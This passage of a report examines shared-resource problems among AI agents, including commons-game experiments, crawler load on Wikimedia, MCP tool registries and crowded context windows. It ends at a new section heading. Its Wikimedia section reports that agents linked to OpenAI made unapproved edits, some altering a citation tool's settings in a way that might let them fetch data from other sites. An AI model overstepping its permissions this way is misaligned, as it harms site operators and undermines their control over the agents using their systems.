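*Kantian Equilibrium in the Age of Multi-Agent Systems*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, tested Kantian reasoning in a commons game based on agents that share local computing resources. It compared agents that maximise their own payoffs with agents prompted to consider what would happen if others followed the same rule. Language models could reproduce the Kantian reasoning, with some qualifications, and the paper suggests that it may be useful in practice. However, the results depended on how the prompt specified the Kantian agent, and weaker models sometimes appeared more effective.

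The El Farol problem suggests one reason wording could matter so much. An agent told to avoid any action that would be harmful if everyone took it will stay home, and so will all the others. An agent told to follow the rule that would work best if everyone followed it will flip a coin. Because such similar prompts lead to different behavior, a developer would have to test the exact wording on the actual resource. Even with the right rule, each agent needs its own source of randomness, as the shared identifiers showed.

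### Strategies for hundreds of agents

All these groups are small, partly because every agent needs a new model call each round. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, avoided the repeated calls by having each model write its strategy once, first in plain language and then as a program that chose an action in every round. A user or developer can read and test such a program before using it, which suits decisions that come too fast for anyone to approve one by one. The method also separates a model's strategy from its skill at reading a long list of past moves.

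The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They asked for strategies that favoured either the group ("Collective") or the agent itself ("Selfish"), and obtained 9,216 in total for three games of 20 rounds:

- **Public goods.** Each agent keeps one unit or contributes it. Contributions double, and everyone receives an equal share.
- **Collective risk.** Everyone receives two units if at least half of the group gives up one unit each.
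- **Common pool.** Each agent takes a small or a double share of a stock. If all take the small share, the stock grows back. If all take the double share, it is gone for good.

In the first analysis, the researchers recorded how each program responded to all 5,461 possible histories of other players' choices in a short four-player game. Collective programs cooperated more than Selfish ones for every model, though Gemini's cooperated less than the other models'. In the second, the researchers mixed a model's Collective and Selfish programs in groups of 4 to 256. Results generally worsened as the Selfish share grew, though at different rates. In the public goods game, Gemini's groups did well even when every program was Selfish, while GPT's all-Selfish groups came close to the worst possible score. In the common pool game, Gemini's programs did well in groups of four, but in groups of 64 they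 reached only half the possible welfare even when all were Collective.

The third analysis simulated what happens when users copy those whose agents earn more. Each of 512 simulated users had an agent from one of the three models with one of the two attitudes. After every set of games, each user compared earnings with one other user chosen at random and might switch to that user's model and attitude. The chance of switching was 50% if the two had earned the same, and rose to 73% if the user had earned the least possible and the other the most. The table shows the population after 2,000 rounds. Welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible outcome to 100% for the best.

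| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Selfish agents took over in the large groups even though the pressure to copy success was mild. Much of this follows from the rules of the games. A contributor to the public good gets back half a unit in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. An agent that takes a double share of the common pool removes an extra 1/8 of the stock in a group of four and an extra 1/128 in a group of 64. In small groups, a cooperative agent is also more likely to meet only other cooperators, and such groups earn enough to attract imitators. The model leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, and Willis and colleagues present the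 results as a sign of risk, not a forecast.

### Who can impose a limit

These results bear on an argument in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026. In its example, agents use up a daily pool of API credits long before the reset, and all the tasks stall, including those of agents that used very little.

A single organisation can solve this with separate budgets. The problem is harder when several organisations' agents share a resource. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* claims that those who restrain themselves then quickly lose out, but it cites no study. The imitation experiment supports the claim for groups of 64, but in groups of four, most users of the common pool kept cooperative agents. How quickly restrained users lose out therefore depends on how many parties share the resource and on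 whether people choose their agents by earnings alone.

The framework lists no control for this failure that a deploying organisation can apply alone. The last row of the table comes from the framework's advice on open environments, where no common rules bind the parties.

| Control | Who can impose it |
|---|---|
| Usage limits, or sustainability goals in agents' instructions | The participating organisations, by agreement; each then enforces them on its own agents |
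| Joint tests in a simulated environment | The participating organisations, by agreement |
| Prices, quotas or rationing | Whoever runs the shared infrastructure |
| Circuit breakers that slow or pause all use when the total gets too high | Whoever runs the shared infrastructure |
| Hard limits on one agent's rate of action and total consumption | The organisation that deploys the agent |

A goal in the instructions is the weakest of these. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* itself warns that agents may not give such a goal the weight their principals intended, and the Kantian prompts show how much the wording can matter.

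Usage limits work only if they also specify when each agent may ask. Suppose each of the four agents in the first example may ask in 50 rounds out of 100. The total matches the capacity, but all four could pick the same 50 rounds. A timetable that admits two agents in odd rounds and the other two in even rounds prevents this, as long as it doesn't matter which rounds they get.

Prices let the most urgent work go first. If a place is worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 cents to the four agents, only the first two will want one at 2.5 cents. But if a place is worth 3 cents to each of them, all four will want one at 2.5 cents and none will at 3.5. No single price then narrows the demand to two agents, so the operator needs another rule, such as drawing lots. The framework describes a similar problem in markets, where buyers' agents all rush to the cheapest seller, then all rush to the next when that seller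 raises its price.

Circuit breakers limit the damage when other controls fail, but they stop light users as well as heavy ones. If all the agents resume on the same signal, they may overload the resource again, as in a retry storm. The framework also calls for keeping the trigger levels secret so that agents can't exploit them, but this makes it harder for a careful agent to know how much use is safe.

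### Penalties among agents

The case for having language-model agents monitor and sanction each other, following Ostrom, is much weaker than the case for limits that an operator enforces. Willis and colleagues mention a study by Piedrahita and colleagues that added punishment to similar games, but they describe research on how to support cooperation among language-model agents as still at an early stage. None of the experiments in this section let one agent penalise another.

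They do offer some indirect evidence. In the bar game, an agent lost a point each time it asked during an overload, in effect a small automatic fine. The Opportunistic agents incurred it in 73.7% of rounds and kept asking. This suggests that penalties may not work well when they rely on an agent learning from experience during a task. But an agent also lost a point for staying away when there was room, so the game didn't test a fine for overuse alone.

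Penalties might work better on the people who choose the agents. In the public goods game, an agent gains 1 − 2/n more by keeping its unit than by contributing it, where n is the group size. A fine above 0.5 in a group of four, or above 0.97 in a group of 64, would make contributing more profitable, and users who copy successful choices would then adopt cooperative agents. Somebody would have to detect every refusal and collect the fine. An infrastructure operator that already meters each agent's use could do this automatically, and the fine would in effect be a price. Agents that share a resource without such an operator would have to do the monitoring themselves, which would take effort away from their own tasks.

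## Public websites and tool registries used by outside agents

The owner of a public website often doesn't know whose agents are visiting, which makes it harder to set a limit for each agent, as the owner of an API account can. The agents belong to many organisations that have no agreement with the site or with one another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes this setting as public infrastructure "with no central governing authority". Outside agents also have a stronger incentive to overuse the site than agents on a shared account do. In the example at the start, each of ten agents bore a tenth of the harm its request did. An outside agent bears almost none, because the site's owner pays for the servers and the delays affect other readers.

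### Why a crawler costs more than a reader

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically, usually in large numbers. The best account of what crawlers cost comes from the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia. Its staff members Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, trace much of the expense to caching. The Foundation keeps copies of recently requested pages in data centres near its readers. Other pages have to come from the core data centre, which costs much more.

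If 10,000 people in one region read the same article, only the first request goes to the core, and the cache serves the rest. But when a crawler reads 10,000 obscure articles once each, nearly all of its requests go to the core. The cache may have dropped those articles by the time another company's crawler requests them, so twenty crawlers working separately could send the core up to 200,000 requests for text that one crawler could have copied for all of them. IBM's *Can humans and bots share the Internet?* cites a count by the technology company Miso.ai that found more than 1,700 different bots on publishers' sites.

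Mueller and colleagues found that bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most resource-intensive traffic, which the core data centre has to serve. On those figures, a bot's page view is roughly 3.4 times as likely as a person's to need the core data centre, though the two percentages may not count exactly the same requests. The staff discovered this while moving systems, when they noticed that little of the resource-intensive traffic ran JavaScript, the code that browsers execute when they open a page.

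Crawlers can also do harm by using up spare capacity. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, Wikipedia's servers handled 2.8 million views of his English page in a day. But many people also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and network traffic doubled. A few of the Foundation's internet connections were full for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some users until engineers rerouted the traffic.

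People caused that surge, but Mueller and colleagues blame crawlers for the lack of spare capacity to absorb it, because the bandwidth used to download images and video had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly through automated downloads. Suppose a connection can carry 100 units and normally carries 40. If a major news event adds another 40, the connection can carry the total of 80. If crawlers have already raised the normal load to 60, the same event fills it. The Foundation did not publish the capacity of its connections, so outsiders can't check whether they could have handled the surge without the crawlers.

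Small sites have less spare capacity. At the Pratt Institute, a research group's database received nearly a million requests a day from disguised bots, or about eleven a second. Willis and colleagues write that crawlers took down "certain sites" that host code by accidentally imitating a denial-of-service attack, which floods a server with requests. They cite only one notice, titled "LLM Crawlers Continue to DDoS SourceHut", which the code-hosting service SourceHut posted in March 2025. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) also names SourceHut among the open-source projects under strain. There is good evidence that crawlers strain these sites, but little evidence that they took down several of them.

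### Training crawlers and agents that fetch pages

Most of these complaints concern crawlers that collect text and images to train models. These crawlers can work from copies that are months old, and their traffic depends on the size of the site and how often they return. An agent that looks something up for a user often needs the current page, and its traffic grows with the number of questions people ask. Twenty crawlers that each copied a million-page site monthly would make 20 million requests a month. Agents that answered 100,000 questions a day from the same site, opening five pages for each, would make 15 million requests a month, and twice that if the number of questions doubled.

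Agents may use less server capacity per page if their users ask about the same popular subjects, but they can also make requests that no cache can answer. In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation accused agents it links to OpenAI of making millions of automated API requests, crawling millions of pages and sending hundreds of thousands of requests to the Wikidata Query Service, which searches a large database of facts, according to InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026). The Foundation suspects that this activity contributed to a partial failure of the query service in May.

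The same agents made unapproved edits, mostly in test areas that ordinary readers don't see. A few edits changed a citation tool's settings in a way that might have let the agents use it to fetch data from other sites. Some agents left notes about their tasks in a public note-taking service, though the Foundation found no evidence that agents used the notes to coordinate.

The traffic totals don't show how much of the load in 2026 came from each kind of visitor. The Foundation's 65% and the 300% surge in automated traffic reported in *AI Bots Keep Overloading Servers. Should Website Owners Keep Paying?* (Montti, 2026) both cover all bots. Site owners would benefit from knowing the split, because a monthly download could replace most training crawls but few of the agents' requests.

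### Asking, blocking and identifying

The oldest defence is robots.txt, a text file that lists the pages a site's owner doesn't want crawlers to visit. Compliance is voluntary, so a site that uses the file to turn away all crawlers blocks only those that comply, perhaps including a search engine or an archive. Those crawlers then get less data than their rivals, which is Hardin's worry about conscience. It is also debatable whether the file applies to an agent that opens a single page because a user asked it to.

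A server can refuse or slow a crawler's requests whether or not the crawler's operator agrees, based on the network address, the name the program gives or its pattern of behaviour. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Quo Vadis, Crawlers?* (2026) reports that the Foundation now blocks or slows about 25% of all automated requests, up to billions a day. It doesn't report how much this reduced resource-intensive traffic, and a blocked crawler can return under another address.

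Some crawlers avoid blocks by imitating people. Around May 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation noticed unusually heavy traffic that looked human and came mostly from Brazil. After improving its detection methods and reclassifying the data, it found that much of the traffic came from bots built to escape detection. *اتجاهات جديدة في استخدام ويكيبيديا* (Wikimedia Foundation, 2026) reports that, after this correction, human page views were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. The Foundation attributes the fall to AI answers and social media. It worries that fewer visits will mean fewer volunteers and donors. If so, automated use would reduce the supply of new articles as well as the capacity to serve existing ones.

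Since March 2026, the Foundation has also limited API requests according to how well the sender identifies itself. About a third of API requests were unidentified at the time, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026). Anonymous requests get a low limit and identified ones a higher limit. Bots that a wiki community has approved are exempt, as are tools that run on the Foundation's own servers, at least for now. The rules make it easier to tell who is using the API, and Ostrom and colleagues found that users of successful commons can identify one another. Logged-in requests are harder to answer from a cache, so the Foundation used to advise programs not to log in. It expects little harm from reversing that advice and plans to improve caching for logged-in users.

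Volunteers have complained that the limits affect the wrong people. PMG (2026), who had recommended four image-description tools at a 2024 Wikimedia conference, wrote that rate limits had since heavily restricted all four. On the mailing list Wikitech-l (2026), another contributor feared that someone who needed a month of discussion to get permission for a small analysis would give up. Someone replied that the exemptions and the higher limits for logged-in users should be enough for most such work. These individual complaints don't show how many volunteers the limits affect, and a count of refused requests would miss anyone who gave up before asking for an exemption.

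Limits on the number of requests count every request equally, however much computing it takes. Crossref, which runs a registry of scholarly publications, announced limits that depend on the type of request in *Refining REST API limits for improved stability and reliability* (2026). It made the change because a few users were sending large volumes of complex requests from several network addresses. Crossref does not say whether these users were AI agents.

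### Making crawlers pay

A proof-of-work challenge makes a visitor's computer solve a small puzzle before the server sends the page. The puzzle takes many guesses to solve but almost no effort to check. If each page's puzzle takes one second, someone who reads 20 pages loses 20 seconds, while a crawler fetching a million pages needs about 278 hours of processor time. At 5 cents an hour, that costs only about $14, so the price alone won't deter a well-funded company. The challenge also delays people with old phones the most.

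The challenge may do more good by stopping crawlers that can't run JavaScript. The Foundation found that little of its expensive traffic ran JavaScript, which suggests that many crawlers would fail. Their developers could fix this by using a real browser. People who turn JavaScript off for privacy or security would also fail.

With payment per crawl, the server quotes a price and sends the page only to crawlers that pay. In principle this corrects the incentive, because crawlers would stop fetching pages worth less to their operators than the price. But a site can only charge visitors it can block, so disguised bots escape the charge. A price that an AI company hardly notices could also shut out a student or a small archive, unless the site can recognise and exempt them.

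A site can remove the reason to crawl it by packaging its content into one large file, or "dump", which companies download instead of requesting millions of pages. The Foundation has long published dumps of Wikipedia's text, and since 2021 its paid service, Wikimedia Enterprise, has offered companies data that programs can read easily, with guaranteed availability. A frequently updated feed could also serve agents.

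The evidence on whether feeds reduce crawling is discouraging. In a discussion below the article she wrote with colleagues, Mueller said that crawlers also take content already available through dumps or Enterprise. She suggested that this is because companies prefer a tool that works on every website to one made for Wikimedia. HaeB, a volunteer editor, replied to the article that the Wikimedia Foundation shared the blame because it had offered no public dump of its images and videos for over a decade.

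That omission matters because downloading those files one at a time is slow under the Foundation's limits. Its robot policy asks crawlers to stay below 25 megabits a second, or about 270 gigabytes a day. Its media collection held 144 million files in 2025. If they averaged 3 megabytes each, a crawler that obeyed the policy would need more than four years to copy them. A company that wanted the files sooner would have to break the rule or negotiate an exception, and a volunteer setting up an independent copy would face the same wait.

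### Registries where agents find tools

Agents can also fill a public resource with material that makes it harder to use. A tool registry is a searchable list of programs that agents can connect to. Many of these programs are MCP servers, which offer one or more tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. In *How are AI agents used?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Stein (2026) counted about 4,900 public tools in January 2025 and 177,000 in February 2026.

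The study also looked for signs that AI coding agents had helped to write the servers. It counted a server as AI-assisted if its project on GitHub, a site where developers publish code, contained any one of these:

- a note in the history of changes that named an AI tool as co-author;
- a settings file for an AI coding tool;
- a change submitted by a known AI account;
- a mention of an AI tool in the description of a change.

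Stein used only evidence from a project's first 30 days, to avoid counting servers whose developers adopted AI later. The share of new servers with such evidence rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the study, gives 55% for January 2026.

The method misses code that a developer copied from a chatbot, so the true share could be higher. But the rise may partly reflect better labelling. Claude Code, which accounts for 69% of the AI-assisted servers, first appeared in February 2025, and coding agents like it sign their work automatically. Code pasted from a chatbot a year earlier would have had no such signature.

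Checking the GitHub method against Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, gave it no real support. Stein ran Pangram on the introductory pages of 197 projects. Pangram flagged 85 and the GitHub method flagged 55, and the two agreed on 53.3% of projects. Two unrelated methods that flagged those numbers would agree on about 53.0% by chance. Both methods could still be accurate, since a person can write the code and have a chatbot write the introduction, or the reverse. But Pangram's results can't be used to estimate how much AI-written code the GitHub method missed.

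### Whether AI-written tools are worse

The 62% figure does not measure quality. A server counts as AI-assisted even if an agent wrote only one line of it, and the study did not test whether any of the tools worked. A fair comparison would need AI-assisted and human-written servers of similar age and purpose. AI-assisted servers are newer on average, so without that matching, faults common in any new and little-used program would look like faults of AI authorship.

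Many MCP servers may have security problems, whoever wrote them. Mitchell (2026), in *Island flags security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers*, reports that the software company Island found at least one concern in 49% of 33,563 server builds, but did not confirm that these were real faults. Automated scans can greatly overcount vulnerabilities. In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an AI agent flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities in about 19,000 servers, and a second agent discarded some as obvious errors. A different model then rechecked 2,287 of the rest and upheld only 438 (19%), which still needed human review.

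### The cost of searching past bad tools

No published measurement shows how much effort agents waste on poor registry entries. If an agent tries matching tools in random order until one works, it wastes one attempt on average when half of them work, and four when one in five works. At 2,000 tokens per failed attempt, four failures use 8,000 tokens. A thousand agents doing the same search separately waste 8 million, none of which comes out of the budgets of the people who published the broken tools. Like the crawlers, the agents repeat work that others have already done, because no agent learns of another's failures.

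Poor registry entries harm agents in different ways. An abandoned tool usually fails visibly, so the agent loses time and moves on. An unreliable tool that returns a plausible wrong answer is worse, because the agent may build on it. Working duplicates are useful as backups, but ten copies of a calendar tool can fill a page of ten results and hide the one tool that does something different. Vague descriptions make it harder to tell these entries apart. SpiderRating's *State of MCP Security 2026* gave MCP servers' descriptions an average score of 3.13 out of 10, though this is a vendor's own scoring system. Long descriptions also take up room in the context window.

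Stein's data give a rough idea of how much sorting a registry needs. The study began with 73,338 possible servers and kept 19,388. It removed duplicates, projects with no GitHub stars, pages that were not servers, and servers without clearly described tools. The 74% it removed were not all bad, since a good new server may have no stars yet. But an agent that searches an unfiltered list has to do some of this sorting itself.

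Many users avoid the problem by choosing familiar names. Servers published by registered companies offer less than 5% of the tools in the study but account for 58% of recorded downloads. This limits the damage from poor entries but makes it harder for a good tool from an unknown developer to attract users. A registry's operator can do better by regularly making a test call to each tool and moving those that fail down the search results. One failed test would spare later agents from trying the same broken tool. These tests easily catch abandoned tools, but the operator has to know the correct answers to catch a tool that returns wrong ones.

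## A context window filled by many tools

Usually only one agent reads a context window, but many parties can add text to it. A developer writes the instructions, several teams or outside companies supply tools, notes carry over from earlier sessions, and other agents send messages. All of this text counts towards one limit, which is 200,000 tokens for many models from 2025 and a million for several newer ones. Mostly the people who supply the text, not the agents, overuse the window.

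### What the window holds before work starts

The text that Claude Code keeps in its context window can take up little space. Anthropic's documentation gives 680 tokens for notes from earlier sessions, 280 for details of the computer and 120 for the names of MCP tools. Unblocked's *Claude Code Context Window* (2026) cites three more figures from that documentation: 4,200 for the system prompt (the product's own instructions), 1,800 for the project's instructions and 320 for the user's general instructions. These six items total 7,400 tokens, less than 4% of a 200,000-token window.

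The total is much larger when the software loads every tool's full description. In a session itemised in *Understanding Claude Code's Context Window* (2025), the system prompt took 3,100 tokens, built-in tools 19,800 and MCP tools 26,500. The MCP figure is probably too high, because Claude Code's counter at the time added the fixed instructions for using tools once per tool instead of once per request. With about 60 tools, this error could turn 15,000 tokens into 45,000.

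Messages from other agents arrive later and can take up more of the context window than everything else. Tessl describes a Concordia University study of ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together. Code review used an average of 59.4% of all tokens, because the agents passed the whole codebase back and forth on every turn.

MCP lets people who have never met add text to the same window:

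1. The agent's software connects to a server and asks which tools it offers.
2. The server returns a definition of each tool, with its name, a description and a schema that specifies the inputs it accepts.
3. The software puts these definitions in the window and sends them again with every call to the model.
4. When the model chooses a tool, the software runs it and adds the result to the window.

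EclipseSource's *MCP and Context Overload* (2026) points out that the people who build MCP servers typically don't design the agents that use them. GitHub, for example, writes its own server and includes as many functions as it can, to suit as many users as possible. An agent that needs three of these functions may receive definitions for forty, and GitHub doesn't see how much of the agent's context window they fill.

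### Ten teams and 200,000 tokens

Suppose ten teams in a company each connect tools to a shared assistant, and each team's tool definitions take 6,000 tokens. Together they take 60,000, or 30% of a 200,000-token window. If a typical task needs only one team's tools, the other 54,000 tokens are useless to it. If the work is spread evenly, nine out of ten sessions that load a team's definitions are for another team's work. Each team therefore gets the full benefit of the tools it adds but bears about a tenth of the lost context space, like the agents that shared an account.

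Tools that fill the context window can harm a task in two ways. One is displacement, which leaves less room for the task. This does no harm until the task needs the room, and then it can stop the task altogether. A task that needs 120,000 tokens still fits alongside thirteen teams' tools, which leave 122,000. A fourteenth team's tools reduce that to 116,000, and the task no longer fits. People may blame the fourteenth team, although every team's tools take up the same amount of room.

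Interference makes the model worse at finding and using what is in the window, even when it has plenty of room. Its severity depends on what the text contains as well as its length. A 300-token definition of a second tool for searching support tickets could do more harm than 6,000 tokens about payroll, because the model has to choose between two similar tools whenever somebody asks about a ticket.

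Both happened at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's account of a talk by two of its staff. More and more engineering teams added tools to a shared MCP server, until agents were loading hundreds of tools into one window. The window reached its limit, and the agents became unreliable at choosing tools. The account describes a real case of the ten-team problem but gives no failure rates.

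### When a full window is nobody else's fault

Many full context windows aren't commons. *i-counted-my-mcp-tools-and-well-yikes.md* reports that saying "hi" to a work assistant left its 200,000-token window 53% full. The author had connected 150 tools, one at a time over several months, and could have removed any of them. This was a housekeeping problem, because the person who benefited from the tools was also the only one who lost the space they took up.

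Microsoft's *Tool-space Interference* makes a similar distinction between systems with one designer and systems that users can extend. Microsoft built Magentic-One, a team of agents that browse the web, write code and handle files. If its coordinating agent picks the wrong helper, the developers can fix the problem by changing any part of the system. But when users connect their own MCP servers, no single developer has tested that combination of tools or can change all of it.

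The window's owner can still disconnect any server, so the window is a commons only in the wider sense used for API keys. It is closest to a true commons when several teams depend on one assistant and none of them is allowed to remove another's tools.

### How much room tools take

The most repeated figure for displacement, that three MCP servers used 143,000 tokens of a 200,000-token window, is too doubtful to use. *MCP Tool Overload* (Pilarinos, 2026) attributes it to a February 2026 measurement by Stephanie Goodman of the company AgentPMT, and names the servers as GitHub, Playwright (which controls a web browser) and a connection to a code editor. *Your MCP Server Is Eating Your Context Window. There's a Simpler Way* (Amzani) credits it only to "one team". *Your MCP Servers Are Eating the Context Window* gives the same figure for GitHub, Slack and Sentry, but Amzani gives 55,000 tokens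 for those three services.

The parts don't add up to the total either. Khoshbakht puts GitHub at about 26,000 tokens and Playwright at 13,647, so the code editor would have needed about 103,000. Even with the largest count for GitHub in the table below, the editor would have needed about 74,000. In January 2026, a month before the reported measurement, EclipseSource found that the same three kinds of server took "over 20%" of a window. GitHub and Playwright's combined 39,647 tokens come to almost exactly 20%. The larger figure may be a garbled version of EclipseSource's, though nothing proves it.

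Other counts have clearer origins. Willison (2025) repeats the developer Geoffrey Huntley's count for GitHub's server alone. mcp.directory's *MCP context bloat* (2026) cites a user's bug report on Claude Code, and Khoshbakht lists 24 connected servers. The five-server figure comes from *Introducing Advanced Tool Use on the Claude Developer Platform*, an unofficial summary of an Anthropic announcement.

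| Connected servers | Tools | Tokens in definitions |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub (Willison) | 93 | 55,000 |
| GitHub (Khoshbakht) | 35 | 26,000 |
| GitHub (mcp.directory) | 27 | 18,000 |
| GitHub, Slack, Sentry, Grafana and Splunk (Anthropic) | Not given | 55,000 |
| Seven servers (mcp.directory) | Not given | 67,300 |
| 24 servers (Khoshbakht) | 290 | 135,000 |

The context used by GitHub's server alone varies threefold with the number of tools it loads, so the number of servers is a poor guide to how much of the window is filled. The bug report dates from before Anthropic corrected Claude Code's counter, so its figures may be too high. But tools can certainly fill a quarter or more of a window, and ten teams using 6,000 tokens each is a realistic case.

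### When there is room but the model chooses badly

Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* defines interference as otherwise reasonable tools or agents making the whole system less effective when present together. If someone adds GitHub's server to Magentic-One, the agents must decide for every GitHub task whether to use the new tools, open the website in a browser or type a command. Each option might work well alone, but having all of them can lead to longer sequences of actions, higher costs, poor recovery from errors or failure.

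The best available measurement comes from Anthropic's tests of tool search, which keeps most tool definitions out of the context window until the model needs them. According to Arcade, a company that sells tools for agents, Claude Opus 4's score on MCP tasks rose from 49% to 74% with tool search on. The model could still use the same tools, so loading all their definitions at once had apparently made it less accurate. But Anthropic was testing its own feature on a model from 2025, and Arcade doesn't describe the tasks.

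Pilarinos also cites RAG-MCP, a 2025 research project in which a model chose the correct tool 43% of the time when a search first picked out relevant tools, and 14% of the time when all the tool definitions were in its prompt. Pilarinos misreads this as accuracy falling from 43% to under 14% as the number of tools grew. The result still supports the case for interference, but the model chose wrongly more than half the time even with the search.

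Irrelevant search results can interfere in the same way as irrelevant tools. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* describes a feature that lets Claude use code to filter web pages before loading them into the context window. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, filtering raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 33.3% to 46.6% and Opus 4.6's from 45.3% to 61.6%. Across this and a second test, the models used an average of 24% fewer input tokens. Some of the gain could come from having room to read more pages, so the test doesn't separate the effects of interference and displacement.

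Length alone may make models perform worse. *The Context Window Is a Commons, and Every Team Is Grazing It* (tianpan.co, 2026) cites research by the database company Chroma in which models did worse with every increase in input length, and clearly worse well before 50,000 tokens. The post also claims that models recall facts from the middle of a long text 15–40% less well than facts at either end, but doesn't name the models or the task. Newer models may handle long inputs better.

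### Loading tools on demand

Tool search lets the model look up tool definitions instead of starting with the full list. The developer marks a tool for deferred loading, which keeps its definition outside the window. When the model needs a tool, it searches by keyword or text pattern. The software then loads the matching definitions, and the model chooses among them. Arcade reports that this cut token use by 85%. In the ten-team example, that would reduce the tokens used by tool definitions from 60,000 to 9,000.

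Tool search is now on by default in Claude Code, which is why MCP tools took only 120 tokens in the first list above. Some configurations, such as older models on Google Cloud's agent platform, still load every tool definition, according to Anthropic's documentation.

The model may now fail to find the tool it needs. Suppose one team's tool "opens an incident record" and a user asks the agent to report an outage. A keyword search for "outage" returns nothing, and the agent may conclude that no such tool exists and send an email instead. If all the definitions had been in the context window, it could have connected "outage" with "incident". Teams can add likely search words to their descriptions, but if every team does this, the search results become crowded instead of the window, as in a public registry.

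A more drastic method lets the agent write a short program that calls the tools, so the definitions and intermediate results don't have to pass through the window. Mcp.directory quotes Anthropic as saying this cut token use from 150,000 to 2,000. In a benchmark that Amzani cites, the saving over ordinary MCP was smaller, at 58% across 12 tasks involving the payment service Stripe. Because the agent runs its own code against live services, this method needs stricter controls than letting it choose from a list of approved actions.

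### Summaries and separate windows

Tool results can fill a window faster than definitions do. Salesforce (2026) built MCP+, which shortens results before the agent sees them. It gives every tool an extra field in which the agent states what information it expects. A second model then extracts the relevant details from the full result, once by summarising it and once by writing Python code to search it. The agent receives both answers instead of the full result.

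Shortening tool results can increase the total number of tokens a task uses. GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* describes a test of RTK, a tool that compresses command output. The compressed output left out details the agents needed, so they reread files and repeated commands. They completed about as many tasks as before, but used more tokens on average and took longer. If a summary shortens a result from 10,000 tokens to 2,000 and the agent then has to request the full version, it receives 12,000 tokens in total and makes an extra call that resends its entire history.

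Those agents noticed that something was missing, but an agent that reads "all tests passed except two minor failures" may not look for the security warning that the summary left out. Keeping the full result in a file, with a pointer to it in the summary, lets the agent check, but the agent still has to decide when to do so.

Sub-agents divide the tool descriptions among several context windows. In the ten-team example, a coordinating agent could have ten sub-agents, each with one team's 6,000 tokens of tools. If the coordinator keeps only a 100-token description of each sub-agent, it holds 1,000 tokens instead of 60,000. The total across all eleven windows rises slightly, to 61,000 tokens, but no agent has to choose from more than one team's tools. The sub-agents also report only their conclusions, so their intermediate steps stay out of the coordinator's window.

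That works only if the software gives each helper its own tools. In January 2026, EclipseSource noted that Claude Code's sub-agents still shared the main agent's tool set. The coordinator also has to know what to tell each helper. If the user mentioned at the start that a customer was under a legal hold and the coordinator leaves this out, the helper may delete the customer's records. Passing on the full history would prevent such mistakes but would fill the windows again, as the codebase did for ChatDev's reviewers. None of these sources measured how much separate windows improve accuracy.

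### An allowance for each team

Tianpan.co proposes treating the window as a budget that the teams divide among themselves. Each block of standing text gets an owner and a token count, and each team gets a quota. An automatic check rejects any update that exceeds the quota. Every quarter, teams remove any text they can't give a current reason to keep. Individual catch shares in a fishery are the same remedy. Tianpan.co reports no test of the proposal.

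The right size for a quota depends on how much of the window the model can use well. Tianpan.co suggests keeping 70–80% of that effective window free. If all 200,000 tokens are effective, ten teams can share 40,000 to 60,000 tokens, or 4,000 to 6,000 each. If interference leaves only 80,000 effective tokens, each team gets 1,600 to 2,400. A company would have to test its own assistant on its own tasks to find the effective size.

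A token quota limits displacement but does little to prevent interference. Two teams can stay within their quotas and still supply nearly identical tools. A team can also meet its quota by cutting the sentence that told the model when not to use its tool. tianpan.co's *MCP Server Sprawl* (2026) describes tools that nobody clearly owns, which no team has a reason to tidy up. To find and fix these problems, somebody has to test all the teams' tools together and have the authority to merge or rename them.

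The quarterly review could also remove tools that are rarely used but essential. According to Tianpan.co, a tool that nobody has used for 90 days is a burden on every request. But a tool that restores a database after a failure might go unused for a year before it is needed. Making such tools available through tool search is better than deleting them, provided the agent can find them in an emergency.

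### Larger windows and cheaper repetition

Roadie's *Why Your MCP Server Might Be Eating Your Context Window* raises the objection that models now have windows of a million tokens. In a window that size, the ten teams' 60,000 tokens take up 6%, and the task that needed 120,000 tokens fits easily. For most agents, tool definitions then no longer displace other content. But very large collections of tools can still exceed the window. Pilarinos reports that the internet company Cloudflare's full set of definitions came to about 1.17 million tokens.

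Caching lowers the cost of sending the same tool definitions on every call. Over 20 calls, 60,000 tokens of definitions add up to 1.2 million. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, the first call is billed for the full 60,000 tokens and the other 19 for the equivalent of 6,000 each, for a total of 174,000. This saves 85.5%, the same as tool search did in Arcade's report, and the agent doesn't depend on a search that could miss a tool.

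The saving lasts only while the earlier text stays the same. According to indepth.dev, changing an older message breaks the match from that point onwards. A team that edits its definitions between sessions does little harm, but if a server changes its list of tools during a session, the agent pays full price again for everything after the change, including other teams' definitions. Summarising old messages to save room has the same effect, so the two remedies can work against each other.

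Neither caching nor a larger window addresses interference. Cached definitions are still part of the context the model reads, and two similar tools are as easy to confuse in a window of a million tokens as in one of 200,000. A larger window may even make the problem worse, because the teams no longer reach a limit that forces them to discuss which tools to keep.

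## A memory store written by many agents

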